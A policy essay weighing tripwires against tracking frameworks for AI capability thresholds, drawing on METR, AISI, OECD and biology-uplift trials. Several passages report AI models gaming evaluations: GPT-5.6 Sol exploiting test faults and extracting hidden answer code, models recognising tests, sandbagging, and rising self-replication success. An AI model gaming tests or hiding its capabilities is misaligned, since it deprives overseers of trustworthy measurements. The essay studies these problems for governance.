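Uncertainty about the future can support automatic responses as well as tracking. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, starts from much the same uncertainty as the RAND report and recommends predefined triggers for the cases where uncertainty is highest. If certain capabilities or patterns of misuse appear, stricter access controls, independent review, closer human oversight or suspension should "activate automatically". Xavier is writing about public bodies such as courts and ministries, which can suspend a tool in their own offices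 and restore it later. He pairs the triggers with reviews every three or six months and acknowledges that he has not tested the framework. His proposal suggests that automatic responses suit an organisation that controls the system and can easily undo a mistake.

### The costs of preparing too early and too late

People often argue that governments should plan for AGI to arrive soon because preparing too little would cost more than preparing too much. A simple formula, which the RAND report does not use, makes the reasoning explicit. Let p be the probability that the dangerous capability arrives, L the loss that preparation would prevent, and C the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile if

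$$pL > C$$

If being unprepared would do a hundred times as much harm as preparing costs, preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm is above 1%. Sarma and colleagues compare the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 instead, the apparent cost of having prepared early is some spending on testing, monitoring and expertise, all of which remain useful.

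The objection is that anyone who imagines a large enough L can justify almost any spending. C is also easy to underestimate. Premature regulation can burden start-ups more than large companies, obstruct open-source development, and hold back defensive uses of AI. It can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost that way. A disaster is more vivid, and people can trace it to a failure to prepare.

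Sarma and colleagues respond by looking for actions that are worthwhile in every scenario, such as building technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a similar discussion among experts and policymakers, including two members of Congress, about warning signs and "no-regrets" actions.

This settles the cases where C is low, but it offers little help with a measure such as withholding a valuable model, which somebody will regret if the danger proves unreal. Tripwires are meant for such measures, because they postpone the expense until evidence has raised p. The argument from unequal costs therefore gives no reason to prefer tracking, and for expensive safeguards it may favour a conditional commitment. But if the test often gives false alarms, a fixed rule will impose C when p is still low, whereas reviewers could take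 other evidence into account.

### Different evidence for different policies

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people often confuse: a capability first exists, then people deploy it widely, and then it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. Each area of policy should track the stage most relevant to it.

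| Policy area | Evidence to act on | Reason | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Demonstrated capabilities | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists | Access to unreleased models and people able to assess them |
| Innovation | None; support continues whatever the forecasts | Research and training take years, and stopping and restarting is costly | Steady investment |
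| Jobs and education | Job losses, wage effects and productivity changes | These effects are measurable and allow a gradual response | Retraining capacity, unemployment insurance and portable benefits |

The gap between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that gaps will stay this long. If AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, job losses could outpace even retraining programmes prepared in advance. Sarma and colleagues also admit that the areas overlap, since one demonstration may both raise security concerns and change investment priorities.

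These differences are a good argument against a single national tripwire that sets off every kind of policy, but not against separate tripwires for separate purposes. For security, the report supplies much of what a tripwire needs, since it identifies the relevant evidence and says policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

### Triggers in a report that warns against trip wires

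The tension is sharpest in security policy. Sarma and colleagues say that a capability is dangerous from the moment it exists, and they observe that this logic underlies the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which "trigger enhanced protocols based on specific dangerous capabilities". Those frameworks contain tripwires, yet a page or so later Sarma and colleagues warn against pre-committing to responses.

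The two approaches can be partly reconciled, because the warning concerns indicators that would "automatically trigger strategic responses", and these include broad matters such as reasoning ability and economic value. Sarma and colleagues also say that demonstrated capabilities should "inform" security policy, since real-world barriers affect whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. Their argument is therefore much stronger against automatic national strategy than against a company's rule that it will not release a model with a particular dangerous capability until a particular safeguard is in place.

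Their reassessment triggers leave the response open, but somebody still has to recognise when AI has reached them. This soon proved hard for the first trigger, the autonomous completion of multiweek software projects. In April 2026, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that would take weeks.

MirrorCode is a test that METR developed with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model has not seen. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks.

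One reader could reasonably say that this met RAND's trigger, and another could object that copying an existing program's behaviour is not a normal software project, in which people have to work out what they want. The model may also have seen the original code in training, although Epoch AI found successes on several programs that passed its check for memorisation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, calls the findings very striking but notes that AI systems still can't solve the hardest tasks. "Multiweek" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the time a machine takes or the time a person would need. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a run on one of the largest tasks that took more than two weeks of machine time, while the toolkit took a machine less than a day and would take a person weeks.

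The second trigger, the automation of more than 50% of AI research, has a similar problem with its denominator. A company whose models write nearly all its code while people choose every experiment could report a figure well above or well below half, depending on whether it counts tasks, hours or decisions. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announces a proposed taxonomy of AI research for tracking which parts are not yet automated, which might give companies a common basis for counting. The companies also hold most of the data, and Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders' estimates to be far less reliable.

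These ambiguities would be serious if crossing the line halted a product. They are tolerable for a review, because a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary meetings, and officials can hold the review while experts still disagree about the trigger. This is the best defence of "review, not action", but it depends on the review taking place. The RAND recommendation does not assign the review to any body or set a deadline. After the MirrorCode results, an official could have decided that the trigger had not quite been met, or that it had but somebody else should respond, without breaking any rule that the report proposes.

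## How a tracking framework works

Sarma and colleagues offer a five-row table in place of tripwires. Each row pairs something officials can observe with a question experts dispute, so that officials know which dispute a new result bears on. Most of these questions are what the RAND report calls cruxes, meaning that people who answer them differently also predict different dates for AGI.

| Domain | Status in early 2026 | What to watch | Disputed question |
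|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) | Level with experts on some tests that resist memorisation, well below them on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Scores on tests of generalisation | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning, or will they reach a limit? |
| R&D automation | AI reportedly makes programming and research much more productive; people still direct strategy and form new hypotheses | Share of AI research tasks that AI does; its part in new research directions | Will AI speed up its own development? |
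| Economic utility | Some workers are more productive; national statistics show no effect yet | Productivity by skill level, depth of adoption, national statistics | How long after a capability appears does the economy change? |
| Compute investment | The largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Cost of training runs; whether capability still rises with spending | Does more computing power bring diminishing returns? |
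| Sensitive capabilities | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Results of national-security tests, as the relevant agencies judge them | Have models moved from knowing about dangerous operations to performing them? |

Officials have to read some rows together. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence on fluid intelligence would be reliable performance on unfamiliar tasks by models that cost $10 billion or more to train. That is at least ten times the cost of the largest runs in the compute row, so nobody could have had this evidence when the report came out. The sensitive-capabilities row is the closest to Karnofsky's tripwires because it concerns what models can already do for an attacker. It isn't linked to a dispute about when AGI will arrive.

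### From a reading to a changed belief

Cyber capability, in the sensitive-capabilities row, is a good example because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published several measurements of it. The starting belief in the table is that models know a lot about hacking but can't do much of it alone.

AISI applies METR's method for the 50% time horizon to cyber tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025, estimated that this horizon was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If task length doubles every T months, it grows over a year by a factor of 2 to the power 12/T:

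$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8 \qquad\qquad 2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$$

If the best model can manage a one-hour task today, the best model a year from now could manage a task of nearly three hours under the old estimate and nearly six under the new one. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that one model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

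How far should this change an official's mind? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the answer in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{reading if the answer is yes})}{P(\text{reading if the answer is no})}$$

The row's question combines whether a model can carry out a long operation without help and whether it could do the same to a company that is defending itself. The reading nearly settles the first question, because a model that only knew about hacking would almost never get through 32 steps. On the second, AISI warned that its evidence doesn't show how models perform against defended systems.

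Suppose an official had put the chance of that at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and considers these readings three times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. The new odds are 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the official can now explain the change and name the test that would shift the estimate again, an attack on a defended network. The framework doesn't set a response for an estimate of 43%.

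In other rows, a new reading would change beliefs less, because it could be much the same whichever side is right. A rising share of automated AI research might mean that progress is about to accelerate or, as Sarma and colleagues point out, that researchers need more automation to keep up the present pace. Rapid adoption with flat national statistics fits the view that AI will spread slowly, but also fits a "productivity J-curve", in which firms reorganise for years before the gains show. In such cases the fraction in Bayes' rule is close to 1, so the odds barely change.

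This is probably the table's most serious flaw as a guide to the disputed questions, since an official could watch some of these indicators for years and learn little. For AI research, the RAND report's own monitoring proposals would partly fix this by tracking the overall pace of AI progress alongside the share of tasks that AI does. If both rose, the case for acceleration would be much stronger.

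### A shared vocabulary

The other benefit Sarma and colleagues claim for indicators is a shared vocabulary. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a well-developed example, its AI Capability Indicators, in a beta version on 3 June 2025. More than 50 experts worked on them over five years. The indicators cover nine domains of human ability. Six concern thinking and dealing with other people: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (including awareness of one's own thinking), and knowledge (including learning and memory). The other three concern the physical world: vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence.

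Each domain has a scale of five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine, while level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that AI receives the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. The rating describes the state of the art, so a particular product may fall short of it. Where good tests don't exist, as in creativity and social interaction, experts use their judgement. AI's ratings across the nine scales were between level 2 and level 3.

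If an education minister and an economist argue about whether AI can replace tutors, they can use the OECD's scales to find out whether they disagree about the level AI has reached, the level tutoring requires, or whether schools should allow the replacement even if it works. Only the first is about AI capability, and more testing would not resolve the last. The OECD intends people to use the scales this way, comparing what a job demands with what AI can do. It also suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Under that benchmark, a company claiming AGI would have to demonstrate level 5 on each scale.

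The OECD scales suit some users much better than others. None of the nine covers cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a security official would get more from AISI's four grades of cyber task, which run from technical non-expert to an expert with at least ten years' experience. Because the OECD scales are tied to human abilities, which change little, people can compare ratings made years apart. But the levels are coarse, so AI can improve a great deal without moving up one.

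Even when a framework's scales stay the same, its ratings need updating. The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024, so they were at least six months old on release, and it planned the first update for the beginning of 2026. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was online by February 2026, still describes a beta version and lists keeping the indicators up to date as a priority for the year. Anyone who used the published ratings in the meantime was describing the AI of 2024, even if the description seemed current.

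### Two working trackers

Epoch AI tracks AI progress from outside both government and the AI companies. Its regularly updated trends database covers computing power, hardware efficiency, electricity use and training costs, and its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Analysts can use the index to compare models that were not all given the same tests, and it can keep rising after models have mastered any one test. Because a single score can't show which ability improved, the index is much more useful for judging whether progress is speeding up than whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Epoch AI publishes its findings for anyone interested, and no official has a duty to respond to them.

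AISI works inside government and focuses on security. Its first trends report drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models, normally with ten runs of each task. The models' success rate on simplified self-replication tasks, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI found no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. In another study, non-experts who used AI models had nearly five times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as those who had only the internet. This is a step towards the experiment with novices that Karnofsky thought nobody could run, although writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out.

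AISI aims to publish "regular editions", but the report sets no interval. It posts some findings between editions, though these can also arrive late. The February estimate of 4.7 months was internal, and newer models had overtaken it by the time AISI published it.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the trends report, lists policymakers, national security partners and AI developers among the users of AISI's findings. Developers use the test results to strengthen their safeguards, so a weakness that AISI finds can be fixed without a threshold to trigger the repair. AISI combines its results in the public report and does not name the models or companies, so an outsider can use the report to follow the trend but not to argue that a company should hold back a specific model.

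### How quickly a status entry ages

The RAND table is a good test of how hard it is to keep such a table up to date. Its fluid-intelligence entry puts models "well below expert level" on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that resist memorisation, and FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems written by experts.

The table's entry for ARC-AGI-2, "well below expert level", was already doubtful when the report came out. An earlier chapter gives scores of roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and roughly 70% for Claude Opus 4.6 as of 20 February 2026. A score of 85% is hard to describe that way unless experts score close to 100%, and the table gives no human score for comparison.

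The part about FrontierMath is easier to defend. The table gives no score for this test either, but *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best result on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, so models may still have been far behind experts in early 2026.

By September 2026 neither half was true. OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and the model scored 97.6% on a version of Tier 4 that Epoch AI had corrected in June. Because of the correction, the 97.6% is only roughly comparable with the earlier 5%, and the ARC-AGI-2 figure is OpenAI's own. Even so, an official reading the RAND table that autumn would have found outdated evidence for a limit on current methods.

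The new scores don't settle whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning. Sarma and colleagues had already asked whether high ARC-AGI-2 scores reflected better abstract reasoning or better methods for that kind of puzzle. But the official would be basing the argument on outdated scores.

Some of this was avoidable. "Well below expert level" has no number or date, so readers can't tell whether the claim is a day old or a year old. The footnote that dates the ARC-AGI-2 scores to a single day is much better practice. The table also lacks review dates, which a tracking framework needs. Naming the best current model would be even harder to keep up to date. thezvi noted in *AI #192* that in autumn 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after its predecessor Argon, and before the public could use it.

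### What upkeep requires

Trackers first need a supply of new tests. FrontierMath's designers meant it to last far longer than ordinary tests, but about 14 months after Tier 4 launched, GPT-6 Astra did so well on it that it could measure almost no further progress. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining tests with new questions every month, tests that a program generates on the spot, and question sets that evaluators keep under strict control. This mixture should become less useful gradually, so that officials don't lose every useful test at once. The OECD plans to start developing tests in 2027 to fill the gaps in its scales and, in the meantime, to survey experts every month.

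Sarma and colleagues suggest asking AI researchers how much AI helps them, but self-reports can be wrong. They cite a METR trial in which experienced software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Records of work would be a useful check on researchers' answers. For AI research, these could include the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the share of code changes they write, and their error rates. Sarma and colleagues want companies to adopt standard formats for these records now, even if they keep the data private, so they could share it quickly later.

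Trackers also need access to models before release. AISI gets this through voluntary agreements, but a tracker that relies on them can lose access to the most important models just when governments most want to know about them. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, press reports in 2026 claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In a letter published that September, AISI wrote that Anthropic was giving nobody outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Britain's AI minister later announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but he acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

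A tracking framework also needs someone responsible for reading the results. The British factsheet lists kinds of user but no official who must respond to each edition, and the RAND table mentions only "appropriate agencies". Giving a named official this job would not commit that person to any action, but it would let a minister or a parliamentary committee ask what the official had concluded.

The review calendar should depend on how fast the indicator moves. If the doubling time is T months and officials meet every d months, the indicator grows between meetings by a factor of

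$$2^{d/T}$$

If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold between annual meetings and about 1.6 times between quarterly ones. Officials who want to see no more than one doubling between meetings must meet at least as often as task length doubles. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 to 4.7 months between November 2025 and February 2026, so they should also be ready to meet more often.

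### Watching without deciding

Frequent reviews make the main weakness of tracking worse in one respect. When task length grows 1.6 times in a quarter, the change looks much like the previous quarter's, and officials can respond with a small revision to a briefing. If the same rate continued for two years, task length would grow about 34 times. Officials would never see a change that large at a single meeting, so they could follow every reading and never ask whether a plan from two years earlier still made sense. A tripwire is a crude way to avoid this, because it compares every reading with the same fixed level. Trackers can do something similar by comparing each reading with the one the current plan is based on, but this still doesn't require anyone to make a decision.

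For example, after about three years of testing, the British government's AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. Its proposed response was still voluntary. AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to help the industry develop best practice, which could later inform formal standards.

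This case is weaker evidence for tripwires than it first appears, though their supporters could fairly cite it as an example of monitoring without making decisions. AISI is a research organisation, and the prime minister had committed the UK in September to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Britain also has no major AI developer, so it is unclear what a British tripwire could have stopped. Unheeded famine warnings are a clearer example of monitoring that doesn't lead to decisions.

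Defenders of tracking argue that monitoring builds the capacity any response needs. A tripwire for cyber capability can't work without testers, suitable tasks, access to models, and people who understand how a simulation differs from a defended network. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, and a regulator would need that testing experience as soon as a new rule took effect.

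This is a good reason for both schools to fund tracking, but it answers only part of the objection. Testing models gives a government practice in measurement, but it does not give ministers legal powers, agreed options or experience of choosing between them under pressure. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI-level systems arrive in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most consequential decisions before the disputed questions in the table have answers.

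## Whether anyone can tell that a threshold has been crossed

Tripwires and reassessment triggers both work only if somebody can tell that a model has crossed them. Sarma and colleagues doubt that people can tell reliably. People could get this wrong because the threshold is worded too vaguely to apply, because the test measures the model's ability inaccurately, or because the test accurately measures something other than the danger. Better drafting helps only with vague wording.

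### Vague wording

In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes a typical threshold from their safety frameworks as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suppose that novices succeed at some step 2% of the time without a model and 4% of the time with one. One evaluator could call that significant help because the success rate doubled, while another could disagree because novices still fail 96% of the time, even though both accept the same evidence.

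Karnofsky sets the threshold at a chance of more than 10%, which would settle that dispute because 4% is below it. His figure is somewhat arbitrary, but a rule needs a threshold that people can apply.

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In some cases its models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it. It blamed the immature science of testing, so sharper wording would not have solved most of the difficulty.

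### Three readings of one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different answers. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same agent software. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

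METR normally scores cheating attempts as failures, and doing so gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

There is no obviously right way to score an attempt in which the model cheats. Scoring it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Yet for some dangers, such as cyberattacks, finding a way around the rules is close to the ability people are worried about.

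Suppose a company had promised to withhold any model with a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours. Its decision whether to release a model would have depended on how it scored cheating and on how much of the confidence interval had to reach 40 hours.

| The company withholds the model if | Cheating scored as failure: 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Cheating attempts discarded: 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Cheating scored as success: over 270 hours |
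|---|---|---|---|
| The central estimate reaches 40 hours | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| The whole interval is above 40 hours | Release | Release | Unclear, as METR gave no interval |
| Any part of the interval reaches 40 hours | Borderline | Withhold | Withhold |

The most natural version of the rule would use METR's standard scoring and central estimate, so the company would have released the model. That was probably the right decision by the rule's own standard, but the reading alone did not justify it. METR used other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours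 would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

This supports Sarma and colleagues in one respect, since people who weighed several kinds of evidence reached a conclusion they could not have drawn from the indicator alone. But the case was fairly easy, because the model seemed to be well short of the threshold. If it had been close, the trend and the other benchmarks probably would not have shown whether it had crossed either.

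Outsiders also had to take some of the evaluation on trust. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. It warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

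### Errors in the method

A time horizon of 40 hours would have been a poor tripwire even if the model had never cheated. None of the roughly 230 tasks in METR's set at the time took a person more than 30 hours, as METR (2026) noted in March, so any longer time horizon was an extrapolation. Many of the task lengths were also uncertain, because when METR (2026) introduced the set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

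The March post also explains a mistake that METR had just corrected. The formula for METR's success curve is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as t, the time a human needs for the task, increases. Until 3 March, METR's fitting software penalised large values of β, which made every curve flatter than the data warranted. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

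A company that measured 45 hours in February and withheld its model might therefore have measured 36 hours for the same model in March. If it had then released the model, critics could have accused it of changing the measure to suit itself, even though the correction was sound. A company can reduce this problem by stating in advance which version of the method counts and by letting someone else decide on corrections.

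Several other sources of error are at least as large.

| Source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Other reasonable curves give values up to 35% lower |
| Tasks available to the public | Leaving them out cuts Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7, but changes most models much less |
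| Errors in human task times | Correcting them might cut the best models' values by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60% |

With this method, a model's estimated time horizon can even fall when its results improve. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve that relates success rate to task length.

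Most of these adjustments would lower recent readings, which suggests that a tripwire on the published figure would go off too early more often than too late. METR also finds that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside its confidence intervals, which are very wide. The danger is that people will base rules on the central figure alone. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the main time-horizon researchers complained that many people overstate the work's precision.

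METR may take some time to measure a new model, or may never measure it, so a company that ties its rule to METR's figures also has to decide what to do when a model has no figure.

### Flawed questions and models that recognise tests

Simpler tests have faults too. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software problems, and the Frontier Model Forum lists it among the common tests of a model's ability to work autonomously. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version with 500 problems. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the full set) had checks that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems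 in training.

Faulty checks make models look weaker than they are, while benchmark problems they saw in training make them look stronger. Nobody can tell from the score which error is larger. A tripwire at 85% on this benchmark would have been clearly worded, but a company would have learned very little from a model crossing it. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

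Sarma and colleagues give a similar example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed the missing text correctly 57% of the time. This suggests it may have seen the questions before, so its MMLU score of 86.4% could reflect some memorisation.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. If it deliberately underperforms, which testers call sandbagging, its low score gives false reassurance. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR found it fairly reassuring that the model's misconduct was easy to see, and said that it might worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it.

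### What the biology tests leave out

Even an accurate score on a biology test may be weak evidence of whether a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes how, within a year, Claude went from doing worse than leading experts on a test of virology troubleshooting to comfortably beating them. Anthropic also gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, and those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed wrote much better plans than those who had only the internet. Scale AI reports that, in a study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI consistently beat an internet-only group and, on several benchmarks, beat trained experts.

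None of these people had to do laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advantage carries over to such work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

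Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these tasks model much of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

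Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

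These results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters who did not yet know the outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of participants would complete the sequence with AI and 12% without. The virologists were furthest from the result. Their median forecasts of 40% and 30% greatly overestimated what novices could do at the bench, especially with AI.

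But the trial doesn't show that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and so few people finished that the comparison had little statistical power. If AI had truly doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. People with AI also got further: on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of them completed the step than of people without AI.

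Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one process. But it was harder in others, because they had only four hours of training in how to use the models and eight weeks to work, rather than the six months Karnofsky imagined. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do.

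### The grey zone

Anthropic's February post describes the resulting position as a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The ambiguity arises because failing a quick test is more informative than passing one.

Suppose evaluators put the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability at 10%. Suppose also that a dangerous model would pass the quick test 98% of the time, and a harmless but knowledgeable one 80%. By Bayes' rule, failing the test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%, but passing raises it only to 12%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the test was useful while models were failing it and became nearly useless once they passed.

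A slower and more realistic test should help, but the laboratory trial left much of the doubt in place. If τ is the level of concern and a study gives an interval from L to U, the result is in the grey zone whenever

$$L < \tau < U$$

If the threshold is AI doubling a novice's chance of success on a typical task (τ = 2), the trial doesn't show whether the models had reached it, because the trial's interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 2. If the threshold is threefold uplift, the same interval is good evidence that the models were below it, at least for novices doing tasks like these. The width of the grey zone therefore depends partly on where people set the threshold.

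The models tested in a trial may also be outdated by the time it ends. Participants got OpenAI's GPT-5 only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the last session, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before that session. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's January post, time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months. That figure is mainly about software, and progress in laboratory help may be much slower, but a trial of earlier models can't show how much slower.

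Most of this delay is hard to remove. Researchers have to recruit novices, get ethical and safety approval, wait for cells to grow, and analyse the results without knowing who had AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025), which describes a smaller pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that even planning and running such a study can take months. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running these studies periodically instead of for each release. A developer could then argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one in the last trial if it scores no higher on the quick tests. If it scores higher, the developer can't make that argument, and it is again unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold.

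In its post, Anthropic mentions an "extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results but doesn't name it. This is very probably the trial by Hong and colleagues, published six days before the post. In September 2025 Anthropic had written that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. Both organisations funded Hong and colleagues, who also thank Anthropic staff for help with design and operations. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic wrote as though the study lay ahead when the trial's last session had already taken place. Anthropic may have meant only that the results were still to come.

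Parry and colleagues show how people might argue less about the next trial. After the results came out, they surveyed 65 of the forecasters again. The median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters also said in advance how they would interpret a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. Recording these forecasts in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to reinterpret afterwards, though it doesn't commit anyone to a set response.

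### Requiring evidence of safety

Supporters of tripwires can reply that a rule doesn't require certainty, because it can specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. One kind of rule requires safeguards only when testers have shown that a model is dangerous (L is above τ). The other kind requires them unless the developer has shown that the model is below the threshold (so whenever U reaches τ). Only the second kind requires action in the grey zone.

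In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Epoch AI concluded that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but that Anthropic's decision was largely justified. Those two judgements are consistent only if the burden of proof lies with the developer.

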